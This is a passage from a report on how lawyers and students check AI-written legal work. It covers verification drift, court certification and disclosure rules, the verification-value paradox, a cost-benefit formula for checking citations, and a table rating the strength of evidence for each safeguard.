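People can also miss errors at the second step, as some dermatologists in the CORA study may have done. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong, reported a similar problem in the Australian legal magazine LSJ after finding it in the work of 28 students. The students had practised checking AI output and knew it could be wrong. Inaccurate descriptions of real sources were more common than entirely invented sources, which were rare.

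One student wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. The source made that claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student correctly reported that automated trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material, but added a year that wasn't in the source. Both sentences sound reasonable, and a reader who searched the source for the main figure would find it.

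Alimardani overlooked several such errors at first and found them only by spending several hours on each assignment. He suggests that people start out cautious but check less as they keep reading fluent, mostly accurate text, and he calls this "verification drift". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the training helped or whether drift was the cause. Students working under deadline may instead have run out of time.

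### Certification and disclosure rules

Some courts require lawyers to state that they used AI or that they checked what it wrote. These rules are aimed at lawyers who file unchecked work. Completing the statement takes little time, but the checking can take hours.

Courts can introduce such requirements in several ways. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites a 2023 standing order from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that required lawyers to certify their use of AI. Courts in the Australian state of Victoria issue guidance through practice notes and directions, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Is legislative reform necessary for safe use of AI in courts*.

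*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort. This is a reasonable account of their incentives, but it doesn't measure their behaviour. Sanctions in 2026 show that at least some lawyers still filed unchecked work. One of the fines came from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, but it doesn't show that the certification required by a judge's standing order failed, because such orders usually cover only that judge's own cases.

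A separate certificate may add little to what a signature already certifies under Rule 11. A second unread statement would probably not have stopped the local lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. A certificate that names the person who read each cited case might work better, because two people couldn't then each assume that the other had read it.

Disclosure could also backfire. If judges examine filings more closely when lawyers admit to using AI, careless lawyers have a reason to stay silent. Requiring everyone to certify their citations, whatever tool they used, avoids this problem.

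Courts could measure the effect of a rule by introducing it at different times in different courtrooms and checking a random sample of citations before and after. Counting sanctions wouldn't be enough, because a new rule may also make judges look harder for errors. The fall in recorded cases during 2026 doesn't show whether rules helped either, because models were also improving.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

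Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers have to check by hand, so its net value (the time and money it saves minus the cost of verifying its output) is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

Stephen Embry, a lawyer, gives a rough example in Xira's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* (2025). A model does research that would have taken a lawyer ten hours, and its answer contains 25 citations. Embry guesses that confirming all the cases and what they stand for could take eight hours or more. That would be at least 19 minutes per citation, and the model would save at most two hours.

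This comparison may be unfair to AI, because the ten hours of ordinary research already include reading cases. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that lawyers have always had to verify their work, including memos from junior colleagues, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that AI-supplied cases take longer to check. A reader replied that AI creates new work, because it can take a long time to establish that an invented case doesn't exist, and lawyers also have to look for what the model left out. Better databases can shorten the search for invented cases, but omissions are a more lasting problem because a list of citations doesn't show which cases are missing.

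Schwarcz and colleagues found that law students worked faster with AI, which suggests that it can save time even when people do some checking. But some hallucinations remained in the finished work, so full checking would have reduced the savings by an unknown amount.

Another reply to Yuvaraj is that lawyers can match the checking to the stakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer needs evidence of how a particular tool performs on a particular task, and should decide how much to verify based on the tool and the task. If full checking is expensive, the lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that are easy to check. The lawyer can also pay for full checking, or check what is possible and accept the remaining risk. Accepting that risk may still expose the lawyer to liability, and the lawyer must still do easy checks, such as confirming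 that a cited case exists.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a statement is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the harm from missing it and *c* the cost of the check, with harm and cost both in hours of work. The check is worthwhile when

*pdH* > *c*.

Suppose 4% of citations are wrong, a check finds three-quarters of the errors, and a false citation in a court filing does as much harm as losing 40 hours of work. A check then saves an average of 72 minutes, far more than the 19 minutes it takes. In a private note that a colleague will research again, an error might waste only two hours. The same check would then save less than four minutes on average, so it wouldn't be worth doing.

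The main weakness of this approach is that people have to estimate *p*, and a persuasive rationale can make a wrong answer seem safe. If verification drift is real, lawyers who decide how much to check as they read will check too little. They should decide how much to check before they open the model's answer, based on how they intend to use it and how often the tool has been wrong on similar work.

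Lawyers can also spend less time checking, without lowering the standard, by citing fewer cases. If the argument needs only eight of Embry's 25 citations, the lawyer can delete the other 17 and check the eight in just over two and a half hours.

### Comparing the safeguards

The ratings below concern evidence that a safeguard helps professionals catch or avoid errors.

| Safeguard | Error targeted | Strength of evidence |
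|---|---|---|
| Commit to an answer first | Anchoring on a wrong AI answer | Weak: no clear gain over AI-first work, and no test with planted errors |
| Show reasons late or on request | Accepting a persuasive but wrong rationale | Very weak: one small study of the public, with no significant effect |
| Use the model as a critic | The professional's own slips and omissions | Moderate for better records and decisions, but no clear benefit to patients |
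| Steer use towards checkable tasks | Errors in answers that are hard to verify | Good for changing how people use the tool, unknown for reducing errors |
| Check citations in three steps | Fabrication, misgrounding and misapplied sources | Strong case for the first step; success at the other two depends on the reader's skill and time |
| Certify or disclose AI use | Filing work that nobody has checked | Uncertain: the case for it relies on incentives, without measured changes in behaviour |
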